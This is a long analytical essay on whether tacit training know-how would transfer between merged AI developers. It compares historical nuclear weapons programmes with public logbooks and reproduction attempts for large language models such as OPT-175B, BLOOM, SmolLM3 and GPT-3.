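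Later programmes saved time because they knew that a bomb was possible and which approaches had worked, so they could drop some of the alternatives that the Americans had pursued in parallel. A programme could save a year this way and lose a year waiting for material, and neither effect would be visible in its total length. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise this, and say that the record cannot support any claim that designing a weapon takes a particular number of months or years.

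In almost every documented programme, the problems that delayed the teams were mainly practical engineering problems, not gaps in nuclear physics. But solving a practical problem doesn't always require tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy or other branches of engineering. They think the history suggests otherwise, but note that the historians they relied on were not trying to answer this question.

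Livermore is a useful case because its designers could use the existing American stock of nuclear material and were not delayed by having to produce it. The laboratory began with a core of about forty people from Berkeley, about half of them new physics PhDs. Los Alamos shared its files with them, but many people there resented Livermore's founder, Edward Teller, for criticising their laboratory, which made it hard for the two groups to work together in person. Livermore's first test failed so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing, and Los Alamos photographers recorded the scene before Livermore's staff managed to pull the tower down with a jeep.

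Livermore had its first successful test in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Its untried designs may explain much of that delay, but its poor relations with Los Alamos must also have made it harder to ask questions of the people who had written the files. A merged company may get a similar result if its managers leave the two teams as rivals.

More recent programmes had other advantages. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to master the design, and Dennis judges that it did little to speed up the programme. This evidence comes from officials' statements and news reports, so it is weaker than the evidence on the Soviet and British programmes. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted and had plenty of computing power, but by 1991, after about fifteen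 years, it had no settled, practical design. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had ended its hopes of using a French reactor, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also report a serious shortage of skilled staff.

### How much outsiders managed alone

There is also good evidence that capable people can succeed without direct teaching. The first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have succeeded, at least in the cases known by 1995. The Soviet, French and Chinese teams did so without prolonged contact with anyone who had built a bomb. The physicists Collins studied, by contrast, had failed to build even a small laser from written sources alone. The weapons teams were much larger, had years to work and had governments that would pay for repeated failures, all of which may have made up for the lack of a teacher.

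In the 1960s, Livermore secretly tested whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this test, called the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory chose three postdoctoral physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and they produced a credible design. The experiment was better controlled than any comparison between countries because the physicists didn't have to build an industry or repair war damage, and the laboratory had experts who could judge the result.

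But the three physicists did not have to make anything, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with making things. The physicists' training had also given them many of the general skills that a weapons designer needs. Their success suggests that an experienced AI team could write a sensible plan for a rival's kind of model from public information. It is much weaker evidence about how often the team would have to stop and repair the training run.

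*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) covers the production of nuclear material rather than weapons design. Kemp studied the history of gas centrifuges, the machines used to enrich uranium, in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic type, developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Declassified American and British government studies supported this view. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp called it "misguided" to believe that all but a few advanced industrial countries have to import the equipment for a weapons programme.

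Kemp's claim is about whether a country can succeed, so it allows for considerable delay. The Iranian engineers in Carrigan's account, for example, found their mistake only after losing a number of machines. A team without a teacher can often learn through repeated failures if each one costs little enough. AI teams can afford to learn this way from small experiments, but much less so from faults that appear only in the largest training runs. Kemp also argues that better manufacturing tools and wider access to information have made the task easier over time, much as the PCR machine did for biologists.

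Dennis takes a middle position. He argues that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of it, which he calls a "show slower", is unlikely to stop the programme. He thinks the Soviet and British teams received little of the Americans' tacit knowledge and reinvented it instead.

MacKenzie and Spinardi would agree with most of this. They accept that knowing a weapon is possible makes it easier to build, and that engineers can learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or other military work. In their newspaper article, they also wrote that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented therefore depends on a very long break, during which most of the people with relevant skills disappear. A merger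 between AI companies would have the opposite effect, because it would put nearly all the people with relevant skills in the same company.

### Knowing how to work with other specialists

The evidence so far mostly concerns what designers and engineers know about their own work. In 2007 Benjamin Sims, writing from inside Los Alamos, replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi that weapons work draws on so many specialties that the people doing it also need a tacit understanding of how to coordinate them. He calls this transactional knowledge. At Los Alamos it decayed after the United States stopped nuclear testing, and staff rebuilt it while working together on a new design.

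MacKenzie and Spinardi do not use the term, but their interviews include a good example. When a factory found a small nick or scratch on a component, it sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s designers at Livermore handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. This presumably worked only if factory staff knew what to mention and designers knew how to interpret their reports. Dukhov's arrival in the Soviet project may be another example, since as a mechanical engineer he would have known how to deal with factories in ways that the physicists did not.

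An earlier pause in testing had also affected the staff's judgement. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Some senior people left, and interviewees recalled that those who stayed, especially the younger ones, came to trust their calculations too much. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how much some weapons deteriorated with age. Merged AI developers would avoid this problem as long as they kept training large models and comparing the results with their predictions.

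Sims's account is more encouraging than the uninvention argument, because in it the knowledge came back. His account calls for some caution, since weapons laboratories benefit if people believe that new design projects are necessary to preserve skills. If he is right, though, a merger could destroy some useful knowledge even if everyone stayed and shared every file. For example, an engineer who knows that a certain colleague reports only serious problems would have to learn a new colleague's habits after a reorganisation. Keeping existing groups together at first could reduce the loss, but the staff would probably still have to build at least one model together before the whole organisation worked well.

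### The American and British exchange of 1958

The exchange between the American and British weapons programmes that began in 1958 is the closest historical case to two rival developers opening their files to each other. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) describes the British bomb as both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent project. The two countries had no permanent nuclear collaboration until 1958, by which time both had tested hydrogen bombs, so each could understand what the other told it. *Exchanging Nuclear Secrets* (Baylis, 2001) calls the range of secrets they agreed to exchange unprecedented.

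The two governments signed the agreement on 3 July, and UK Parliament's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958) records that it came into force on 4 August. They held the first meeting, which lasted three days, in Washington later that month. The Americans presented a written report and gave more detailed explanations in person, covering nine types of weapon that were in production or soon would be. The British described their own weapons in return.

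In *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, Vance (1958) told the president that some of the British information "generally paralleled" what the Americans had provided. The AEC, or Atomic Energy Commission, ran the American programme. According to one of its quarterly reports, in ICAAD's archive of declassified documents, it became obvious during the meeting that British research was advanced, and some British developments seemed likely to benefit the United States, although Britain had done little work on one aspect of weapon safety. So the two sides needed only days to find out roughly where each was ahead.

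Learning the details took more contact. The British invited American observers to their September tests at Christmas Island, where two people from Los Alamos watched a large explosion and learned about the instruments used to measure it. The Americans invited British observers to their own tests in October. By the end of that month the two sides had met four times, including one meeting mainly about test instruments and another about intelligence on Soviet weapons. The visits let each side see equipment in use and ask about it, which was what the Glasgow physicists had needed from Moscow. The pace also depended on Eisenhower, who by law had to approve what the Americans disclosed.

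According to another commission document in the ICAAD archive, the Americans did not want to adopt any complete British weapon but were very interested in particular developments. Two leading AI developers would probably also borrow selectively from each other, fitting a data selection method or a training technique into their own system. They would have less to learn than if they adopted the partner's whole way of working. But they would have to find out whether the borrowed part still worked in its new setting, and its inventors might not know either.

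The documents from 1958 record what each side disclosed but contain little about how long the other side took to use it successfully. They are good evidence that two mature teams can compare their work quickly, but weak evidence about the speed of transfer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* reports that American and British laboratories were still exchanging information under the agreement nearly 65 years later. Both countries kept producing new knowledge in that time, so the length of the exchange does not mean that they were slow to learn.

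A later collaboration, on gas centrifuges, gives a better idea of the work involved. Krige (2012), in *Hybrid knowledge*, found that American and British engineers exchanged knowledge in the 1960s through a series of in-person meetings over several years. They were still improving the machine, so those years included invention as well as teaching. By the end it was hard to say which country had contributed which ideas, and the two governments argued about it. A merger of two AI companies would remove most of the reason for such an argument, since one company would own the results, but it would still be hard to tell afterwards how much each team had learned from the other, or when.

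## What public logbooks and engineers' accounts show about training runs

AI training runs are better documented than the early weapons programmes, which historians had to reconstruct from interviews and declassified papers, often decades later. A few AI developers have published their logbooks (dated records that a team keeps during a run) or written detailed accounts soon after a run. These list what broke, what the engineers tried, and sometimes who told them the answer.

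### OPT-175B and BLOOM

The best-known logbook is Meta's 114-page record of training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters built to match GPT-3. Meta trained it around the end of 2021, using 992 A100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, for about two months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in all. They estimated that the run had also restarted automatically at least 70 times, based on the difference between the number of machines replaced and the number of manual restarts.

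It was harder to know what to do when the loss diverged, meaning that it rose and did not come back down, than to recognise a dead machine. The engineers could rescue the run by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, but they had to choose the checkpoint. They noticed that when the loss diverged, the scaling factor that the software used to stop very small numbers from rounding to zero tended to collapse, and the signals in the model's last layer tended to grow sharply. They therefore restarted from points where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals shrank.

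That rule is now explicit knowledge, since anyone can read it in the paper. The paper also describes some failed experiments, such as one with a simpler optimizer (the method that updates the parameters), in which progress soon stalled. But its table of settings gives a single peak learning rate for the model, while the engineers changed the rate several times as trouble arose. Someone who copied the table would not have known when to change the rate.

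BLOOM, a model of almost the same size, had a much smoother training run. BigScience, an open collaboration that Hugging Face launched, trained it on 384 A100s from March to July 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, one or two chips failed each week. Meta's team replaced about twelve machines a week on a cluster two and a half times as large. The BLOOM engineers saved a checkpoint every three hours and kept spare machines ready, so they lost an average of an hour and a half of training per failure. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, reports only one loss spike, from which the run quickly recovered.

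The BLOOM engineers may have been lucky, but they had also already spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model whose loss kept diverging. They blamed the number format, FP16, which can't hold values above about 65,000. Engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft, who had trained a 530-billion-parameter model, also advised them against FP16. The team switched to BF16, which takes up the same space but covers a far wider range with less precision. OPT-175B used FP16, so much of what Meta's engineers had learned about watching the scaling factor was of little use to anyone who changed the format.

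The BLOOM team also benefited from contact with experienced people. Microsoft's developers spent many weeks on the project's needs, and Nvidia's developers answered many questions. This looks like the pattern among Collins's laser builders, except that the BLOOM team worked out the most important lesson partly by itself.

Some faults appeared only when the team first used all 48 machines. The software froze until the engineers turned on one debugging setting, and it froze again until they divided the optimizer's work into smaller groups. Small experiments could not have revealed either problem, and the team did not get the chips until the last moment. Hugging Face describes the two months before launch as the hardest part of the project. Once the run started, one person could usually watch it alone.

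### How the SmolLM3 team found its bug

Hugging Face's account of SmolLM3 gives more of the reasoning. The team had 384 chips for about a month and ran into four problems in a row. Within hours of launch, training speed fell steeply. The team listed what had changed since its ablations: the dataset was larger, the planned run was longer, and some hardware might have deteriorated. Monitoring showed slow disk reads whenever the speed fell. The shared storage was full and had begun moving training data elsewhere, so the team copied all 24 terabytes to each machine's disks.

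The speed still dropped from time to time. The engineers could reproduce the drops on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. They found that the drops shrank when they planned a shorter run. The data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips, was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps. The team had changed loaders since its previous model and had never used the new one for a large pretraining run, so it copied the old loader back in.

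The loss looked noisier with the old loader, which reminded the team of a shuffling bug from a few years earlier. They found that the loader was reading long files in order, so one poor file of code could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour. A team without that memory would probably have spent longer on the problem or accepted the noise.

The next two days went smoothly. Then, at about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, was scoring lower on tests than SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion, had at the same stage. The loss was falling and the scores were rising, but too slowly. The team had already tested every change to the architecture and the data, so it suspected the few remaining differences in the training software. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across chips. SmolLM3 needed two chips, while SmolLM2 had fitted on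 one. Nobody had tested tensor parallelism separately, because the ablations had used it too and their results had made sense.

The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the new recipe, once with tensor parallelism, which splits layers across chips, and once without. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores. Comparing the parameters of the two versions, they found that both halves of each split layer had started from the same random seed, the number that determines the starting values. This made the halves correlated when they should have been independent. The engineers fixed this by adding each chip's position to the seed. They found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, checked the repair with further runs and restarted training from the beginning.

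An outsider with the recipe and the finished SmolLM2 would have lacked SmolLM2's scores from partway through training, which were the clue that started the search. The loss curve alone looked healthy. The outsider also would not have known which parts the team had already tested, or that the older model had never needed tensor parallelism. All of this could be in files that a merged partner could have on the first day. But somebody would still have to think of comparing the two models at the same stage, and believe the result enough to throw away 1 trillion tokens of training.

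The restart and the debugging around it took about 11% of the project's GPU-hours, and ablations took another 26%.

### What OpenAI's engineers said about GPT-4.5

Leading companies rarely publish anything comparable, but in 2025 OpenAI released a conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who trained GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes with quotations, the team began preparing about a year before training started but still expected to start the run with unresolved problems and fix them along the way.

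The team had several faults open at once, with symptoms that seemed unrelated. The cause was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library on which much AI software depends, but when the team voted on the likely cause, this answer got the fewest votes. The function failed only in a rare situation that most users would never encounter. One of the resulting faults was a crash that happened perhaps once in hundreds or thousands of steps, so rarely that the team could easily have ignored it. An engineer found the faulty line by reading the code, and correcting it resolved all the symptoms.

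The vote is evidence against giving experience too much weight, since some of the most experienced engineers in the industry ranked the true cause last. Their refusal to tolerate a small unexplained fault helped more, and it resembles the patience that the Glasgow physicists said they had learned from Checkhov. Experience did not make the monitoring reliable either. One of the engineers compared it to reading tea leaves, and the team said that runs that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time.

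GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. When Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch at that point, one of the researchers guessed five to ten people. Hugging Face says two or three people could probably pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 if they had enough computing power.

These figures are experts' guesses about their own field, and they leave out many people. Hugging Face's figure covers only the main pretraining work, and neither figure seems to include those who built the cluster or wrote the underlying software. The two numbers from OpenAI also refer to different models, so they don't show that the same job came to need dozens of times fewer people. Still, if the guesses are roughly right, a merged company could transfer its knowledge of older models by moving a handful of people and a code base. The methods for the newest model would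 be much harder to transfer, because they are still spread among hundreds of people.

### How know-how becomes code

A small team can repeat an old training run mainly because software now does much of what engineers used to do. Typically, an engineer encounters a fault, recognises it the next time, writes a check for it and then automates the check. Eventually, new staff use the check without knowing about the original fault.

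Recovery from hardware failures has gone furthest in this direction. Foreman (2026) compares Meta's runs in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk about training at Argonne National Laboratory. OPT-175B needed 35 manual restarts on about 1,000 chips. Llama 3's largest model had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 chips, and software recovered from 99% of them automatically. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips that spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 14 for OPT-175B if each of its servers held eight chips. Better hardware may explain much of that improvement, but automation explains why so few interruptions now need a person.

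Argonne's engineers built what they learned into options that users can add to the launch command. One option stops a job that has printed nothing for 30 minutes. On an evening in May 2026, a run stopped printing output after step 37, without an error message. The software stopped the run, replaced a machine without any evidence that it was the faulty one, and restarted the run. Training continued with nobody present. A sensible guess can be enough if the software can make it easily and try again.

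Deciding what to do about loss spikes has been harder to automate. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes an attempt in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Every 30 minutes, a monitor reads the recent loss. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and at some point exceeds 1.2, the monitor restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began.

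The thresholds come from one run. The large model's loss averaged 0.88 towards the end of the first phase but was mostly about 1.0 in the second, which used different data, so a healthy run would then have met the first condition nearly all the time. According to the report, engineers must reset the thresholds if the normal loss changes. A merged partner who copied the monitor without that warning could get many needless restarts, or miss real trouble if its own model's loss was normally much lower.

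The large model's pretraining run went back past its latest checkpoint 40 times. In one case the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place, as did most further attempts. It got past the spike only after going back to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later more spikes appeared, and the run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a somewhat earlier one worked. The software handles ordinary spikes by itself. The K2 Team deliberately let the monitor keep retrying on persistent ones, because repeated failure is the signal for an engineer to step in and decide how far back to go.

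A better design can make the skill of choosing a restart point less necessary. The *K2-Horizon* report counts 154 loss spikes in the part of the large model's pretraining that the team kept, and 222 more in parts that it discarded. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens with no loss spikes. The two projects differed in architecture, optimizer and data, so it is hard to say which choices explain the difference in spikes. A team that inherited Arcee's design might never need to learn the skill.

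Some developers also write down what a healthy run should look like before it starts. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the open project Marin published a predicted final loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model, and that the finished model's loss was lower. The K2 Team found that four of its models followed almost the same loss curve once the team adjusted for their different final values. With a reliable prediction, a newcomer could notice that a model was learning too slowly, even without experience of earlier runs. Such a prediction might also have exposed the SmolLM3 bug sooner, since the faulty version had a higher loss than the corrected one.

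Code can also preserve mistakes. SmolLM3's seed bug was in Hugging Face's own training software, so every user who split layers would have inherited it. Foreman expects three practices to work anywhere: running a basic test after every software update, evaluating the model's abilities and using spare machines. But he thinks teams must choose the optimizer again and redo much of the tuning for each new configuration. Argonne's attempts to train an 80-billion-parameter model support him. Three optimizers failed within 14 steps, and the one that failed first had looked safest in a short preliminary test. Muon, which Arcee used without a spike, failed at Argonne in a long run of a much smaller model. Two merged teams could therefore agree to use the same method and still need weeks of experiments to make it work for both.

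### Marin's loss spikes

A team may not use a remedy even when it is public. Marin's retrospective on an earlier 32-billion-parameter model describes frequent spikes during the first 70,000 steps. The team asked other developers for advice, and some said the run was doomed while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. According to Marin's working log, the team was less worried because the model was far ahead of the project's earlier ones for the computing power used.

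The engineers limited the size of the updates, first in one way and then in another. On a tip from Luca Soldaini, they also adopted a method that OLMo, another open model project, used to skip bad updates. These measures made the spikes less severe but did not stop them, and the team accidentally switched one measure off for several thousand steps. By step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable. The team rebuilt the optimizer's records from an earlier checkpoint and then tried the Muon optimizer, but neither worked for long.

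Marin's team eliminated the spikes by adding QK-Norm to the partly trained model. This change to the architecture limits the size of the values the model uses to decide which earlier words matter. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. Researchers on OLMo and at Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm helps large models in this way. Marin's team had considered it at the start but, with what it calls "some hubris", relied on its experience with a smaller model that had been stable without it.

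That decision was defensible, since a trial with 70 billion parameters had also been stable and Meta seems to have trained larger models without QK-Norm. The team had the relevant information but could not tell how much it mattered for this run. An engineer who had seen the same failure before might have settled the question, although Marin had already consulted several experienced people and they disagreed.

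Two more faults appeared in the last stage of training. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a common test of school mathematics, because the training data contained the test's questions in a different format from the one used in the evaluation. The team had already corrected the software that prepared the data, but its cluster still held an old copy. The loss also shifted suddenly because the software had shuffled the data badly. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with different mathematics data and a better shuffle. The discarded attempt had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the number used to train the finished model.

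### What would have prevented these faults

The table sorts ten of these incidents by what would probably have helped most. Some of the judgements are debatable.

| Incident | Run | What would have helped most | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software froze on the full cluster | BLOOM | A written note | Not given |
| Shared storage moved data during training | SmolLM3 | A written note | Not given |
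| Old data still contained test questions | Marin | A written note | Part of 1.07 trillion tokens |
| Loss kept diverging in FP16 | BLOOM's 104-billion-parameter trial | Someone who had seen it | Several months |
| Poor shuffling | SmolLM3 | Someone who had seen it | About an hour to reshuffle |
| Poor shuffling | Marin | Someone who had seen it | Part of 1.07 trillion tokens |
| Spikes that QK-Norm cured | Marin | Someone who had seen it | Not given |
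| Both halves of a layer used one seed | SmolLM3 | Nothing, as it was new to the team | 1 trillion tokens |
| Rare bug in a summation function | GPT-4.5 | Nothing, as it was new to everyone | Not given |
| Spikes that returned at the same steps | K2-Horizon's largest model | Nothing, as the cause is still unclear | Dozens of restarts |

The two shuffling faults make the best comparison. They differed in detail, but both teams were feeding their models related text in long stretches. Hugging Face had seen such a fault in the past and fixed it before the main run got going. Marin had begun to suspect its shuffle, but found strong evidence only near the end of training. If the two teams had belonged to one company, Marin might have saved some of that work by describing the symptom to an engineer who remembered the earlier fault and could explain it in a minute.

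A merger would help most with faults of this kind, if the people who remember them are available during the other team's runs. Months of formal teaching would probably add little. Written notes would also become available immediately, but engineers would have to search them before launching, without knowing what will go wrong. AI agents could do some of that searching. A merger would help least with faults new to both teams, although more people could look for the cause.

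The seed bug is the hardest to classify. It was new to Hugging Face's team, but other developers had been splitting layers across chips for years, and some may well have known the rule. In a merger, a partner with its own software could have trained the same small model on both systems and noticed the difference, so merging teams have a reason to keep both code bases for a while.

The table cannot show how much training knowledge is tacit, because engineers write about memorable faults and teams are more likely to publish an account when they have a finished model to release. Most of these accounts also come from open projects below the frontier, which gain from openness and have fewer secrets to protect. The GPT-4.5 conversation is closer to the frontier, but it is a short public discussion in which a company describes its own success. Frontier runs use more chips and newer methods, so a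 larger share of their faults may be ones that nobody has seen before.

Logbooks also record actions better than reasons. The K2 Team published the logs of 58 training runs, and its report shows that the team rolled the large model back to step 196,000 but gives no reason for choosing that step over a later one. Marin's working log is unusual because the team wrote down its reasoning before it knew the outcome. Later summaries can also get facts wrong. Foreman's slides list "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM, but BLOOM's own paper reports only one.

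In these accounts, capable teams often solved unfamiliar problems in days, though a few took months. None of the accounts follows a newcomer, so they don't show how long an engineer from another company would need to earn colleagues' trust to decide when to stop a run.

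## Attempts to reproduce large models from published accounts

Attempts to reproduce a model show how far one team can get using what another has published. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but released neither the model's parameters nor its training software, and several groups then tried to build an equivalent. Many of them had good engineers but no access to OpenAI's files, so they were in roughly the same position as a rival developer before a merger.

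*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, is the main history of these attempts. Cottier compared nine models, including GPT-3, and corresponded with some of their developers. He counted a reproduction as successful if a team trained a model from scratch with the same architecture and came within 2% of the original's benchmark scores. By that standard, Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful declared attempt to reproduce GPT-3, about 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

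| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |

These cost estimates are rough, and Cottier's 90% range for GPT-3's total cost runs from $15 million to $130 million. Zhang and colleagues at Meta, who built OPT-175B, estimated that experiments and downtime about doubled the cost of their run, which would put their total nearer $3.5 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI used, so the fall in cost is weak evidence of how much Meta had learned.

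The 78 days are more useful for estimating a merger than the 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and Meta's publication. Meta published about four months after training ended, so roughly sixteen months must have passed between the GPT-3 paper and the start of the project. Once the team started, it had a trained model in eleven weeks, despite dozens of restarts recorded in its logbook. The team was also experienced, since Meta had already trained smaller models of the same type, with up to 13 billion parameters.

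### Whether OPT-175B really matched GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues followed GPT-3's published settings closely, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. Their model, OPT-175B, roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard language tasks. Its average score was close to GPT-3's when the prompt had no worked examples, but fell behind when the prompt included one or more. On one reading test, the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even by running OpenAI's own model through its paid service. They suspected that OpenAI had tested the model differently, so the GPT-3 paper may have left out details of the evaluation as well as the training.

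People who used both GPT-3 and OPT-175B thought OPT-175B was much worse. In January 2023, Cottier added a note to his study saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM very likely had significantly less overall ability than GPT-3. He told one critic that he would probably no longer call OPT-175B a successful reproduction. Some of the complaints may be unfair, because OpenAI had improved GPT-3 since 2020 and users were comparing OPT-175B with the newer version. But if the complaints are mostly right, nobody had openly reproduced GPT-3 after two years, and the estimate of 23 months is too short.

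*Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (February 2023), a blog post, suggests several reasons. Some concern information that OpenAI kept secret. OpenAI used a classifier to remove poor web pages from its training data, while the OPT and BLOOM teams did not, and nobody outside could see exactly how OpenAI had prepared the text. OPT-175B was also trained on less distinct text. Its 300 billion training tokens came from a collection of 180 billion, so much of the data must have been repeated, whereas GPT-3's 300 billion came from a collection of 500 billion.

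Other suggested reasons look more like missing judgement. The BLOOM team added an extra normalisation step in its early FP16 experiments to keep training stable. According to the post, the team kept the step after switching to BF16 because it did not realise how much the new format helped, although the step is known to make models worse at tasks given without examples. The post also blames the many changes that Meta's engineers made during the OPT run. By contrast, Google's engineers changed almost nothing while training the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, except that when the loss spiked, they went back about 100 steps and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data.

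These explanations are all guesses made afterwards. Testing one properly would have required training another model of the same size, which would have cost too much. Zhang and colleagues say that developers seldom report the changes they make during a run, probably because they can't afford to test each one separately. They also released their code as the "final source of truth", since their paper might omit a detail they considered standard practice or had overlooked. The laser builders' circuit diagrams had similar omissions.

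### Who was held back by what

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was founded to reproduce GPT-3. It got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model finished in January 2022. Training it took less than a third of the computing power used for GPT-3, and it performed clearly worse. Two people did most of the work, on chips that CoreWeave, a young cloud company, provided free because it wanted someone to test them.

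Sid Black, the largest contributor, told Cottier that a shortage of chips held the team back more than a shortage of talent. The model's size therefore seems to reflect the team's computing power more than its skill. Cottier thought it 65% likely that the team could have reproduced GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough chips. He warned, however, that people tend to underestimate such a job before they have done it, as the physicists who planned Los Alamos did.

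Stella Biderman, another of the main contributors, told Cottier that EleutherAI's team had already trained several models with 1 billion to 6 billion parameters and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She also thought the team had probably been a bit lucky. Their result is therefore poor evidence of what a team can do from papers alone, though it is better evidence of what one can do when people elsewhere are willing to answer questions.

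DeepMind passed GPT-3 much sooner with Gopher, which it finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Gopher was not an attempt to copy GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Google, whose own research teams were then separate from DeepMind, took about 18 months to pass GPT-3 with PaLM.

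Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but were slower than OpenAI because they had not yet seen how useful such models would be or how predictably the models would improve with size. A merger partner that has made a discovery of this kind can probably explain it in a meeting and persuade the other partner with its test results.

For most other developers, according to Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, computing power was the main barrier and expertise came second. Cottier estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% range from 3 to 81 times. Salaries understate the difficulty of getting expertise, since a developer may be unable to find suitable people at any salary. He thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or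 more, including debugging them. Still, the spread of models like GPT-3 supports his conclusion that computing power was the greater barrier. By September 2022 he had found 13 such models, including GPT-3 itself, and as far as he could tell a well-funded AI company had helped to build every one. Image generators spread faster, and training one of them, Stable Diffusion, took only about a sixth of the computing power used for GPT-3.

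### How far money can replace experience

Cottier also made a simple model of the trade between talent and money:

B = K × Q × C × D / U

- B is the project's whole computing budget in dollars.
- Q is the amount of calculation in the final training run. For GPT-3 it is about 314 million petaFLOP, where one petaFLOP is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations.
- C is the list price of renting enough chip time for one petaFLOP if the chip always ran at full speed. For an A100 on Google's cloud, it was about $0.0026.
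- K is the project's total computing divided by that of the final run. If K is 3, the team uses twice as much on experiments and failed attempts as on the final run.
- D is the fraction of the list price that the team actually pays. Cottier uses 0.63 for a team that rents for a year and 0.3 for one that owns its chips.
- U is utilisation, the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves.

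Good engineers raise U, and experienced researchers lower K because they need fewer attempts. Cottier therefore puts these on one side of the equation, together with D, and calls the result the talent factor:

U / (K × D) = Q × C / B

For GPT-3, Q × C is about $816,000, which is what the final run would cost at list prices on perfectly efficient chips. Dividing this by a team's budget gives the talent factor the team needs, which is about 0.82 for a budget of $1 million and 0.082 for $10 million. The table shows one way to reach the required factor with budgets of $1 million, $3 million and $10 million.

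| Budget | Factor needed | U | K | D | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | A leading AI company with its own chips |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | A start-up with four engineers who each have a year's experience |
| $10 million | 0.082 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | Four people with two years' experience between them |

A team with $1 million would have to know almost exactly how to train the model on its first attempt. With $10 million, it could rent its chips, run them at less than a third of their full speed, and use five times as much computing as the final run needs. Cottier was 70% confident in the broad conclusion, allowing for the budgets and talent requirements to be off by up to a factor of two.

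The name "talent factor" is slightly misleading, because D depends mostly on who owns the chips. Between the first and last rows, D accounts for a factor of about two, while U and K, which do depend on skill, together account for about four. So in Cottier's example, an inexperienced team needs roughly four times as much computing as an expert one to get the same model.

The few measured values suggest a smaller difference between teams that already have some experience. EleutherAI achieved a utilisation of 0.38, compared with about 0.47 for OPT-175B and between 0.46 and 0.58 for PaLM, depending on the definition. Its K was only about 1.5. The figures for SmolLM3 give 1.6, although that model is much smaller. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier, however, that a group learning from scratch might use ten times as much computing on preliminary work as on the final run. Two merged rivals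 would both be experienced, so neither should need nearly that much computing to learn the other's methods.

Published knowledge can save about as much computing as skill can. In March 2022 DeepMind published a paper reporting that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Using DeepMind's published formula, Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, could match GPT-3 using a third as much computing.

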